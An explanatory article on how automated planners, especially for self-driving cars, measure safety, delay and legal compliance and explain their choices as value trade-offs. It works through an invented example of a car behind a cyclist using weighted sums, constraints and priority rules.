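# Explaining automated plans as trade-offs between safety, efficiency and legal compliance

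## Planners, values and explanations

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner is a program that searches for a course of action, called a plan, that reaches a goal at the lowest cost. Planners route robots through buildings, schedule switching in electricity networks and choose manoeuvres for self-driving cars. Their plans often give up some of one benefit to gain more of another. For example, a detour takes longer but avoids a crowded corridor. People affected by a plan may want to know why it gives up as much as it does. A value is something the plan ought to respect or promote, and an explanation by values describes how much safety, time or legal compliance the plan gives up, and for what gain.

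### How a planner finds a plan

A planner needs a model of its task, which a person usually writes. The model lists the states the world can be in (for a car, its position, its speed and the distance to a cyclist ahead), the actions available in each state, the state each action leads to, and the cost of each action. One or more states count as the goal. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that turns the current state into the goal state, and the cost of the plan as the sum of the costs of its actions.

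A planner could find the lowest-cost plan by listing every possible sequence of actions and adding up the costs of each, but ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give $10^{20}$ sequences, which is too many to check. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each partial plan is from the goal and extend the most promising ones first. Whatever the search method, the planner minimises only the costs in the model. If the modeller assigns a cost to time but none to frightening cyclists, the planner will return plans that frighten cyclists whenever doing so saves time.

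Actions do not always have the effect that the modeller expected, and other people on the road make choices of their own. The standard model for planning under this kind of uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions and costs as before, but in place of a single next state it gives a probability for each state that might follow an action. ("Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the present state came about.) A fixed sequence of actions is of little use here, since nobody knows in advance which states will arise. The planner looks instead for a policy, which is a plan that prescribes an action for every state that may arise. If $\pi(s)$ is the action that policy $\pi$ prescribes in state $s$, the expected total cost of following the policy from $s$ is

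$$J^{\pi}(s) = c(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, J^{\pi}(s')$$

The first term is the cost of the next action. The second is the average remaining cost, with each possible next state $s'$ weighted by its probability. The remaining cost is zero at the goal. The best policy has the lowest $J$.

For example, suppose a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist and its policy is to stay there. Each ten seconds of following adds ten seconds of delay, and the cyclist has a one-in-six chance of turning off the road in that time. The expected delay $J$ then satisfies $J = 10 + \tfrac{5}{6}J$, so $J = 60$ seconds.

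A planner needs a separate number, or measure, for each value, such as expected injuries for safety and seconds of delay for efficiency. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, apply the formula once per measure, so a robot's route has an expected travel time and an expected number of collisions as well as one combined cost. Keeping the measures separate matters because nobody can tell from the combined cost alone what the plan gave up.

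### A car behind a cyclist

The same car serves as an example throughout. It is following a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which traffic law generally forbids drivers to cross. Its planner has found four plans. The case and all its figures are invented. The figures are meant to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of real risks.

| Plan | Serious injuries per million such manoeuvres | Seconds of delay | Seconds over the line |
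|---|---|---|---|
| A: follow the cyclist | 0.2 | 60 | 0 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 2.0 | 5 | 0 |
| C: cross the line and leave a wide gap | 0.3 | 10 | 5 |
| D: cross the line partly | 1.2 | 8 | 3 |

Some choices between plans need no judgement about values. If a fifth plan were as risky as C but slower and longer over the line, the planner could discard it. Planning researchers say that C dominates such a plan, meaning that C is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A plan that no other plan dominates is called non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal.

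All four plans in the table are non-dominated. A is the safest and B is the quickest, so no plan dominates either of them. Only A is at least as safe as C, but A takes fifty seconds longer, so it doesn't dominate C. Likewise, only B is at least as quick as D, but B causes more injuries.

Every plan sacrifices some value. A takes a minute longer than B. B is legal but has ten times A's injury risk. C is nearly as safe as A and nearly as quick as B, but the car spends five seconds on the wrong side of a solid line. D is a lesser offence than C and two seconds quicker, but with four times as many injuries. A plan is called non-dominated only because no other plan beats it outright. To choose among the four, somebody has to decide how much an injury, a second and an offence count against each other.

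### What values add to an explanation

Suppose the car carries out plan C on its way to a depot, and a passenger asks why it pulled out. An explanation by causes would be "A slow cyclist was blocking the lane." One by goals would be "To reach the depot." One by values would be "Staying behind would have taken fifty seconds longer, and the lower risk and five more seconds of legal compliance did not justify the delay."

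All of these can be true together. But if the car had stayed where it was, the cyclist would still have been in the lane and the depot would still have been the destination. The cause and the goal fit plans A, B and D as well as C, so neither explains to the passenger why the planner chose C. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, dismiss "because it got me closer to the goal" for much the same reason. It states the obvious, while the person asking wants knowledge that they believe the system has and they lack. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, draw a related distinction between describing how a plan works and explaining why the planner suggests that particular plan.

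A person who asks for an explanation usually has an alternative plan in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the planner chose one plan rather than a stated alternative, which the literature calls the foil, so the answer depends on the foil. Compared with A, C saves fifty seconds but adds 0.1 serious injuries per million manoeuvres and five seconds over the line. Compared with B, C avoids 1.7 injuries per million but adds five seconds of delay and five seconds over the line. If the passenger names no foil, as in "why this plan?", Chakraborti and colleagues treat every other plan as the implied foil.

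A foil also shortens the answer, because the explanation can leave out whatever the two options have in common. Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes a software agent that picks up its own key card before fetching coffee from a staff kitchen. The full explanation for picking up the card has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The explanation for picking up its own card instead of a colleague's has two parts: its own card was available, and the agent preferred to use that one.

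That second part is what psychologists call a valuing. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues take the term from Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their own behaviour with three types of reason: desires ("I wanted coffee"), beliefs ("Ann was in her room") and valuings, which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome. The researchers asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a choice of coffee. People preferred a combination of valuings and beliefs, or a concrete comparison such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop". The bare claim that this was the best coffee available came last in two of the three groups. In a second survey, the presence of valuings predicted people's preference more strongly than any other component.

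These surveys measured which explanations people like, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they understand. Winikoff later found some evidence that contrastive answers raise trust and perceived understanding, but no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. The cyclist example is a stronger argument for explaining by values, because when several plans reach the goal and none dominates, only the weighing of values separates them.

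People are also most likely to go on disagreeing about values. Chakraborti and colleagues see two main gaps that an explanation may have to close. Either the user cannot follow the planner's computation, or the user has a different model of the task, such as an outdated map. Because costs are part of the model, a disagreement about values is formally a gap of the second kind, but correcting the user's map cannot close it. A passenger who accepts every figure in the table and follows the planner's calculation may still prefer plan A.

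### Where the idea came from

Explanation was an early concern of artificial intelligence. Expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to cases such as medical diagnoses, recorded their chains of inference and printed them on request. In the early 1990s, planning researchers began attaching to each plan a record of why it would work. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 survey by Baier, Keane and colleagues, traces the main device of this tradition, the causal link. An action is in the plan because its effect makes a later action possible, and so on up to the goal. Such a chain explains what an action is for but does not compare the plan with another one.

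Comparison between plans became central in 2017, when Fox and colleagues listed six questions that people should be able to answer from a planner's behaviour. Two concern replanning and one concerns tasks that the planner cannot solve. The other three are why the planner chose an action, why it did not choose the one the user would have chosen, and why its plan is more efficient, safer or cheaper than the user's. According to Fox and colleagues, the last two cannot be answered until someone chooses a measure for comparing plans. If one plan is longer and the other more expensive, either may be better "depending on the relative values of time and money". When the user and the planner apply different measures, Fox and colleagues accept an explanation that points this out, provided the planner's plan is better by its own measure. Sukkerd and colleagues later built explanations that describe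 the trade-off itself. Their robot explains that it rejected a route five minutes shorter because it would bring 0.4 more expected collisions, and it cites non-dominated alternatives so that the user can see the available options.

A separate line of work, which began from ethics and law, asked how a machine could reason with values. In 2003, Bench-Capon proposed in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* that the strength of an argument depends on the social value it advances. For example, "stay behind, because crossing the line is illegal" attacks "cross, because waiting wastes a minute". According to a later overview, Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, such an attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. The car therefore stays behind the cyclist unless the audience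 ranks time above legality. This makes clear whose values determine the decision. In its basic form, though, the ranking ignores amounts, so a minute of delay counts the same as an hour.

The value-driven agent, which Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson developed for a robot that helps an elderly person, uses numerical scores to compare actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works. The robot has six possible actions, such as reminding the patient to take medication, warning that it will notify an overseer, or recharging its battery. Each action has a whole-number score for each of seven duties, which include minimising harm and respecting autonomy. The score is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A learning program takes pairs of actions about which ethicists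 agree and derives a principle for ranking actions. Under this principle, one action is preferable to another if the difference between their scores on each duty reaches a lower bound set for that duty. A negative bound allows the preferred action to do somewhat worse on that duty. The robot ranks its actions by this principle and performs the highest-ranked one.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, argue that the principle that guides a robot's behaviour can also justify it. At the time, their robot acted on such a principle but could not use it to explain its own choices. Liao and colleagues point out that the knowledge behind those choices was implicit in a decision tree and in the cases from which the program had learned, and they propose translating it into explicit arguments.

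Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, brought the two lines of research together. He imagines a driver who runs red lights while taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and later defends this by saying that a life mattered more than traffic law. Langley wants machines that can give this kind of account. He observes that a goal gives a chain of actions an end point, while a numerical function shows how a plan handles trade-offs, and he suggests using both. He also proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that a system able to explain its decisions and follow social norms needs nothing more to justify itself.

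Interest has grown since, but with little agreement on terms. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles, relatively few of them from before 2015, and found that authors often use the word "value" without defining it. Terms are just as loose in work on driving. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) contains templates for explaining a manoeuvre by the vehicle's goal, its beliefs about the situation and the expected behaviour of the other road user. The passenger behind the cyclist would learn a good deal about the conflict from such an explanation, but not how much risk the car accepted to save fifty seconds.

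### Questions for builders and judges

Anyone who builds a planner that explains itself by values, or who has to judge one, needs answers to these questions:

1. How can one put numbers on safety, efficiency and compliance, when an injury rate of 0.2 per million manoeuvres is far too low to observe on a test track?
2. Should the planner add the numbers into one cost, treat some of them as limits, or rank the values in order of priority?
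3. May the solid line enter the sum at all, or does a legal rule settle the matter before any weighing starts?
4. If the planner uses weights, who or what supplies them?
5. Can anyone show that one set of weights is better than another, or do weights only record somebody's preferences?
6. How far could the weights move before the planner chose a different plan?
7. How does a program get from the table to a sentence that a passenger can use?
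8. How would one find out whether that sentence gives the considerations that in fact produced the choice, and whether the passenger understood it?
9. Which parts of the choice of C over A can its makers justify to someone who would have stayed behind the cyclist, and which parts remain a choice?

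## Measuring safety, efficiency and compliance with rules

A planner can weigh safety against delay only after someone has assigned each a number. Modellers obtain such numbers in quite different ways, even though the ones in the cyclist table look alike, and not all such numbers can meaningfully be added together.

### Three kinds of measure

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measure. A count of events is the expected number of times something bad happens, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. A standard measurement is a quantity with an accepted unit, such as travel time. A non-standard measurement is a scale that the modeller makes up because no accepted unit exists. In their example, the scale rates how much a robot intrudes on the people in a building. Driving through a public area is not intrusive, through a semi-private area is somewhat intrusive, and through a private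 area is very intrusive. The modeller assigns a penalty to each level.

The planner handles all three the same way, by adding up the expected amounts over the whole plan. The modeller also records which features of the task the function depends on. In the robot's model, each location has an area type, which determines intrusiveness, and each movement has a distance and an obstacle density, which determine time and collisions. An explanation can then trace a bad score to particular rooms or corridors.

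It makes sense to add up collisions or minutes, but not levels of intrusiveness. Suppose the penalties for the three levels are 0, 1 and 3. A route through four semi-private areas scores 4 and a route through one private office scores 3, so the planner prefers the office. A second modeller agrees about which areas are more intrusive but picks 0, 1 and 5. The office now scores 5 and the planner prefers the other route, although the building and its occupants are the same. Both modellers know only the order of the levels. To add penalties, they would also need to know how many "somewhat intrusive" passages are as bad as one "very intrusive" passage, which they cannot measure.

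Sukkerd and colleagues accept that such a sum has no well-defined meaning, and they leave it out of their explanations. Instead, the robot reports in terms a user can picture, saying that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. But their planner still minimises a weighted sum that includes the penalties, so the counts describe the plan without showing the made-up numbers that helped to select it.

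In the cyclist table, injuries are a count of events and delay is a standard measurement. Seconds over the line are harder to classify because the second is a standard unit, but the modeller chooses to treat five seconds over a solid line as a worse offence than three.

### Safety as probability times harm

Injuries are easy to understand but hard to count in advance. At plan A's rate of 0.2 serious injuries per million cyclists, a test fleet would have to follow five million cyclists to expect one. The planner therefore has to use a model to estimate the rate before the car moves.

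*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The program calculates this risk for each road user and each candidate trajectory, which is a path with the time at which the car reaches each point. To find the probability $p$, a neural network predicts the most likely path of each of the other road users, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The program then uses this spread and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the chance of contact at each moment.

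Harm $H$ runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If two parties A and B with speeds $v_A$ and $v_B$ meet at an angle $\alpha$, their speed relative to each other, $u$, follows from

$$u^2 = v_A^2+v_B^2-2v_Av_B\cos\alpha$$

With masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, the collision then changes A's speed by

$$\Delta v_A = u\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

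The fraction divides the change between the two parties, and the lighter one gets most of it. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, turns the change in speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The term $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a sample of American crash reports, separately for vehicle occupants and for pedestrians and cyclists. The curve gives the probability of an injury medically graded as serious or worse.

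Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and are moving at 4 metres per second. The relative speed is 6 metres per second, so the cyclist's speed changes by 5.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. With invented coefficients $c_0=5$, $c_1=0.4$ and $c_{\text{area}}=0$, harm to the cyclist is 0.061. If the car is travelling at 14 metres per second instead, the relative speed rises by two thirds, to 10, and harm nearly quadruples, to 0.23.

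These figures fit the earlier table if the car overtakes at 10 metres per second. Plan B's 2.0 injuries per million then correspond to about 33 collisions per million, and plan C's 0.3 to about five. Plan C's wide gap makes a collision less likely. Driving more slowly would also make plan B safer, mostly by making a collision less harmful.

One more step turns the risks at successive moments into a single risk for the trajectory. Suppose the cyclist's risk during plan B is 0.6, then 2.0, then 1.2 per million. Adding these would give 3.8, but the three moments are not independent chances, since a cyclist who wobbles into the car's path at one moment is probably still there at the next. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore take the maximum over time:

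$$R = \max_t\; p_t H_t$$

This gives 2.0. If harm is the same throughout, the true figure lies between the maximum and the sum, so their rule gives the lowest value that figure could have. The rule also assigns the same risk to one second beside a cyclist as to ten seconds at the same distance.

Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification. It covers uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not errors in detecting them or controlling the car. In their simulations, the harm in accidents differed somewhat from the calculated risks. They attribute this partly to the model and partly to the small number of accidents.

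### What the harm model leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age, sex and quality of life out of the model, citing the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. But the same collision is more likely to kill an 80-year-old cyclist than a 30-year-old one. If the model included age, the planner would leave the older cyclist more room. However, if the car could avoid only one of the two, it would tend to steer towards the younger one, because the expected harm would be lower. Leaving age out prevents the car from choosing between them on that basis, but it also understates the risk to older people in every ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

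The model also leaves out property damage, on the grounds that personal injury must take priority. That is a good reason to rank property below people, but not to leave it out. If two trajectories are equally likely to injure someone but one also scrapes a row of parked cars, the harm measure rates them the same.

Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but their scale counts both equally. It gives the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, so even a broken thigh bone counts as much as a death. When they fitted the curve, they also chose to treat the two sides of the vehicle symmetrically, so that a bias in the crash data would not count against front-seat passengers.

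A simpler measure of harm, which needs no crash data, is the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) suggest it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. For people standing still, this energy grows with the square of the change in speed. Three collisions at 6 metres per second then count as 108 units and one at 10 metres per second as 100, so a planner would choose the single hard collision. With the logistic curve above, the three lighter collisions add up to 0.18 and the hard one to 0.23, so the planner would choose the three, although both measures are reasonable stand-ins for injury.

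### Efficiency

Time is the easiest of the three values to measure, but modellers measure it in different ways. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, study a car behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines. They measure efficiency by the driver's patience. The score is 1 until the car has followed for a certain time, then is multiplied by $e^{-0.2}$ every second, so five seconds later it is 0.37. Studies that link waiting to impatience support a falling curve, but hardly this particular one, since the same constant, 0.2, appears in all four of the paper's curves, including two that depend on distance rather than time. A passenger with a watch can check a claim of fifty seconds' delay, but nobody can check a patience score of 0.37.

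A measure of progress is necessary because a car that never moves breaks no speed limit and hits no one. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the share of the planned route that the car covers. Their planner scored 0.91 and a replayed human drive scored 0.93, while a planner that did nothing would score close to zero. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests with traffic signs, multiplies compliance with a sign by arrival at the destination. If a car crashes halfway through a turn, nobody can tell whether it would have obeyed the sign.

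### Scoring a broken rule

In a rulebook, the formalism that Censi and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, a rule is a function that assigns every possible drive a number. Zero means full compliance, and a higher number means a worse violation. A rulebook also orders its rules by importance. Censi and colleagues give three possible scores for a speed limit of 45 km/h: whether the car ever exceeded the limit, how long it did so, and that time multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one drive spends 20 seconds at 50 km/h and another spends 5 seconds at 75 km/h, with no other speeding. The two drives are equally bad by the first score, the 50 km/h drive is worse by the second (20 versus 5), and the 75 km/h drive is worse by the third (150 versus 100).

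| Score | 20 s at 50 km/h | 5 s at 75 km/h | Which drive does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | neither |
| Seconds over the limit | 20 | 5 | the fast one |
| Seconds × largest excess | 100 | 150 | the slow one |

Censi and colleagues reject the yes-or-no score because a car sometimes has to break a rule for a more important reason, and the score should then help it break the rule as little as possible. Under a yes-or-no score, a car that has exceeded the limit once can't improve its score by slowing down. Multiplying by the largest excess, however, exaggerates brief peaks in speed. If the slow drive reached 75 km/h for just one of its 20 seconds, its score would jump from 100 to 600, as if it had driven at 75 throughout. Adding up the excess second by second would give 125.

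Many researchers now write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A formula is either true or false of a given drive, so to grade violations, the driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) uses robustness, the margin by which a drive satisfies or breaks the formula. For "the speed is always at most 45", robustness is the smallest value that 45 minus the speed takes during the drive. The slow drive gets −5 and the fast one −30, however long each lasted. Legal drives get positive margins that grow as the car slows, so a planner that maximised robustness would drive at 10 km/h unless the modeller set all positive values to zero.

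In *OVPD* (2026), a dataset from a Chinese driving competition, a car starts with ten points and loses one for each violation. Speeding therefore carries the same penalty as driving the wrong way, and violations after the tenth do not lower the score.

Hajieghrary and colleagues score each rule by the share of the whole drive without a violation, including the time when the rule does not apply. One of their typical drives has 187 time steps. If a stop sign applied during ten of them and the car ignored it in all ten, the car would still score 95 per cent. They point out that rules that rarely apply score high almost automatically, and they use the figure only to compare planners in identical scenes. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each rule of the UK Highway Code a graded score from −1 to +1, averaged only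 over the moments when the rule applies.

Measuring compliance with priority rules requires information about who has the right of way, as well as speeds and positions. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 20 automated driving systems in a Chinese competition against requirements derived from traffic law. The violations suggested that many systems represent other road users as physical objects but do not represent who has the right of way. Such a planner cannot measure whether it has failed to yield, even if it measures distances accurately.

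Sometimes no plan can score zero for violations. The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea deal with ships in pairs, so a ship's duties to two other vessels can conflict. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, describe a ship that has to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn to starboard for a vessel crossing its path. Its plan needs a separate score for the duty to each vessel. In seven simulated encounters, they also checked whether each violation was unavoidable, either because legal requirements conflicted or because no available manoeuvre would have complied, which a count of violations alone would not show.

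### Does compliance come in degrees?

Researchers disagree about whether compliance can be a matter of degree. Suryana and colleagues grade it on behalf of a policymaker who forbids overtaking. Their score is 1 while the car keeps to its lane and falls gradually as the car moves over the line, and they average it over the drive. The score is 0.82 when the car is one metre over the double line. If the car stays there for five seconds of a twenty-second drive, the average is 0.95. When the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist were given equal weight, overtaking with a small gap ranked best of the four trajectories and staying behind ranked worst. Suryana and colleagues say they do not endorse the violation, and they concede that law enforcement may treat compliance as yes or no.

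There is a good case for that view, because the driver either crossed the line or did not, and an average of 0.95 makes a plain offence look like near-perfect compliance. But when every available plan breaks a rule, a yes-or-no score can't distinguish a small violation from a large one. In the cyclist example, it would also remove D's legal advantage over C. D's only remaining advantage would be a gain of two seconds, with four times the injuries.

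The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns whether the car broke the law and the other concerns by how much. A score that is zero only for full compliance shows both, provided that nobody averages it with the lawful parts of the drive. It does not determine whether a planner may trade the violation for something else.

The size of a violation also differs from the size of its penalty. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the Highway Code into a form that programs can apply, treats them separately. Failing to comply with a traffic sign carries a £100 fine and three penalty points, but the law excuses some violations from any penalty. A modeller who measured violations by their fines would record an excused violation as no violation.

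### Scoring the action itself

A modeller can attach a moral score directly to an action instead of measuring what happens, such as an injury, a delay or a car on the wrong side of a line. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) gives every action and every fact a number, negative if it is morally bad and positive if it is good. The paper does not require these numbers to be consistent with each other. An action may be neutral even though all its effects are bad, because on some ethical views actions are right or wrong in themselves.

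Different principles use different scores. Their version of deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong regardless of their results, forbids any plan that contains an action with a negative score. Their version of utilitarianism adds up the scores of all facts that hold when the plan ends, and permits the plan only if no reachable outcome has a higher total.

Suppose a modeller gives "cross the solid line" a score of −1 and every other action zero. The deontological principle then forbids C and D and permits A and B. The length of the crossing makes no difference, and neither does B's injury risk, because injury is an outcome, not an action. Even the utilitarian principle cannot account for this risk, because facts in this system are either true or false. The modeller can give "the cyclist is injured" a score, but cannot represent a two-in-a-million chance of it.

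Scores for actions can represent the view that a lie or a broken promise is wrong regardless of its effects, which a count of injuries can't do. Like the penalties for intrusiveness, these scores are harder to check than injury counts. Crash data could show that plan B causes four injuries per million rather than two, but no observation could show that crossing the line deserves −2 rather than −1.

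### How measuring goes wrong

One common fault is counting the same thing twice, which can change which option scores best. Krarup and colleagues illustrate their method with the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. They score the five deaths at −5 and their absence at +5, and the single death at −1 and its absence at +1. Doing nothing scores −5 + 1 = −4 and pulling the lever scores 5 − 1 = 4, a difference of eight. Scoring only the deaths would give −5 and −1, the same order but a difference of four. If pulling the lever also wrecked the train, and the modeller scored this once, at −6, the order would depend on the doubling. Pulling the lever would score −7 with single scores, worse than −5 for doing nothing, but −2 with doubled scores, better than −4 for doing nothing.

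Double counting is often hard to see. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a planner with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. To find such an overlap, a modeller can change one outcome on paper and see how many of the measures change.

Another fault is to measure something convenient that usually accompanies good driving. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on cars that learn to drive by maximising a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A car that follows such a hint will be slow to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The fault shows when a plan scores well but looks wrong to people watching it,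 or scores badly but looks right.

Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how much one such proxy, similarity to a human driver, can distort an evaluation. Two of their 25 rules required the car to stay close to the path that a human driver had taken on the same road, so the human drive scored 100 per cent on them by definition. In 150 simulated scenes, their planner scored 10.1 percentage points below the human on these two rules, but only 0.04 points below on sixteen rules about safety and law. That small average difference includes a drop of more than two points in keeping to the speed limit, offset by gains on other rules. With all 25 rules averaged together, the planner scored lower than the human in 44 scenes and higher in 32. On the sixteen rules alone, it scored lower in 30 and higher in 34. The researchers were scoring their own planner with their own rules, but the comparison still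 shows that similarity to one human driver is a poor measure of good driving.

Knox and colleagues also propose a quick way to test a reward function, which is to pick two drives that everyone would rank the same way and check whether its scores give that ranking. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of nine published reward functions gave the crash the higher score. A wrong ranking shows that the reward function has a fault, but not whether the fault is in a measure or in its weight.

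The hardest fault to notice is a value with no measure, because it shows only when two plans with the same numbers affect somebody very differently. The cyclist table has this fault. Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which cyclists sped up and left less room beside them when a car followed them for long, a sign that they felt unsafe. Plan A keeps a car behind the cyclist for a full minute, but the table has no column for how that feels to the cyclist, so an explanation built from the table would present A as the considerate choice.

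## Constraints, weights and priority orders

After measuring each plan, a planner still has to choose between plans that are good in different respects. Engineers can set limits that a plan must meet, add the measures into one cost, or rank the values by importance, and many planners mix these methods. Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control*, treated some of a car's duties as constraints and others as costs. A constraint holds whatever the plan would gain by breaking it, so it is a natural counterpart to deontology. A large enough reduction in another cost can outweigh a cost, and Gerdes and Thornton, in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, accordingly pair cost functions with consequentialism, the view that only results matter.

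### Constraints

If the modeller makes the solid line a constraint, the planner discards plans C and D before it compares anything else. A second constraint, of at most 0.5 serious injuries per million manoeuvres, removes B, so the car stays behind the cyclist. Engineers can also make collision avoidance a constraint by restricting the car to paths that miss every other road user. The car will then choose a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whenever one is available, no matter how much speed or comfort it loses.

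The resulting explanation is short: "Both ways of crossing the line were forbidden, and squeezing past was too dangerous." A passenger can check this against the table, but it leaves out how the ban on crossing affected travel time and safety. To measure those effects, an engineer can rerun the planner without that constraint. If it then picks the quickest plan within the injury limit, that plan is C, so the ban delayed the passenger by fifty seconds and spared cyclists 0.1 serious injuries per million.

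Constraints fail when no plan meets all of them. If the modeller also requires a delay of at most 15 seconds, none of the four plans qualifies, and the planner cannot choose one unless somebody has already decided which limit to relax.

A moving car also always has some chance of hitting someone, so a constraint of zero risk would forbid driving altogether. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A workable limit on risk therefore has to be above zero, and somebody has to choose it. Alternatively, the car's behaviour can vary with the probability, as in Thornton's (2018) *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, which uses a form of Markov decision process to adjust the car's speed according to how likely a pedestrian is to cross.

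### Weighted sums

The most common method multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. If $m_i(\pi)$ is the value of measure $i$ for plan $\pi$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest

$$J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, m_i(\pi)$$

The cyclist example can be scored with weights of 100 for each serious injury per million manoeuvres, 1 for each second of delay and 2 for each second over the line. These weights are invented, like the rest of the example.

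| Plan | Injuries × 100 | Delay × 1 | Time over the line × 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follow | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| B: squeeze past | 200 | 5 | 0 | 205 |
| C: cross, wide gap | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| D: cross partly | 120 | 8 | 6 | 134 |

The planner chooses C. Doubling all three weights would double every total without changing the choice, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio sets how much of one quantity the planner will trade for another. Here the planner will add up to 100 seconds of delay per manoeuvre to avoid one serious injury per million manoeuvres, or a little more than three years of total delay for each injury avoided.

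Weighted sums make contrastive explanations easy, because they only require subtracting one plan's row from another's. Plan C saves fifty seconds over plan A, and the planner counts C's extra risk as ten seconds and its time over the line as another ten. The passenger learns exactly how much the planner traded for how much, and can object to a particular weight.

On the other hand, a weighted sum lets enough of one benefit outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose oncoming traffic rules out C and D, and the road ahead is long. The weighted sum is 205 for plan B and 20 plus the delay in seconds for plan A, so the planner squeezes past the cyclist once the expected delay exceeds 185 seconds. Raising the weight on injuries only raises that threshold. A modeller who thinks no delay justifies B's risk has to add a constraint that excludes it and use the weights to choose among the plans that meet the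 constraint.

Users can also set the weights after the planner has done its work. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act under many different sets of weights, and the user then chooses a set and receives the matching plan. For the car behind the cyclist, a user who tried every set of positive weights would see plans A, B and C, but never D.

### Why no weights select plan D

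Plan D is non-dominated, so it would be natural to expect that some weights favour it. To see that none do, imagine a car that tosses a coin and carries out B on heads and C on tails. Its expected results are the averages of theirs:

$$\left(\tfrac{2.0+0.3}{2},\ \tfrac{5+10}{2},\ \tfrac{0+5}{2}\right) = (1.15,\ 7.5,\ 2.5)$$

Plan D has 1.2 injuries per million, 8 seconds of delay and 3 seconds over the line, so the coin toss is better on every measure. With positive weights, its weighted cost is therefore lower than D's. That cost is also the average of the costs of B and C, and the cheaper of two plans never costs more than their average:

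$$\min\big(J(B),J(C)\big)\ \le\ \tfrac12\big(J(B)+J(C)\big)\ <\ J(D)$$

So for any weights, at least one of B and C has a lower weighted total than D. The mixture is only a step in the proof, so the car never needs to choose at random.

If a passenger asks why the car did not move only partly over the line, the explanation is that no weighting of the three measures would have favoured that plan. This explanation is unusually strong because the passenger can accept it even while disagreeing with every weight the planner used.

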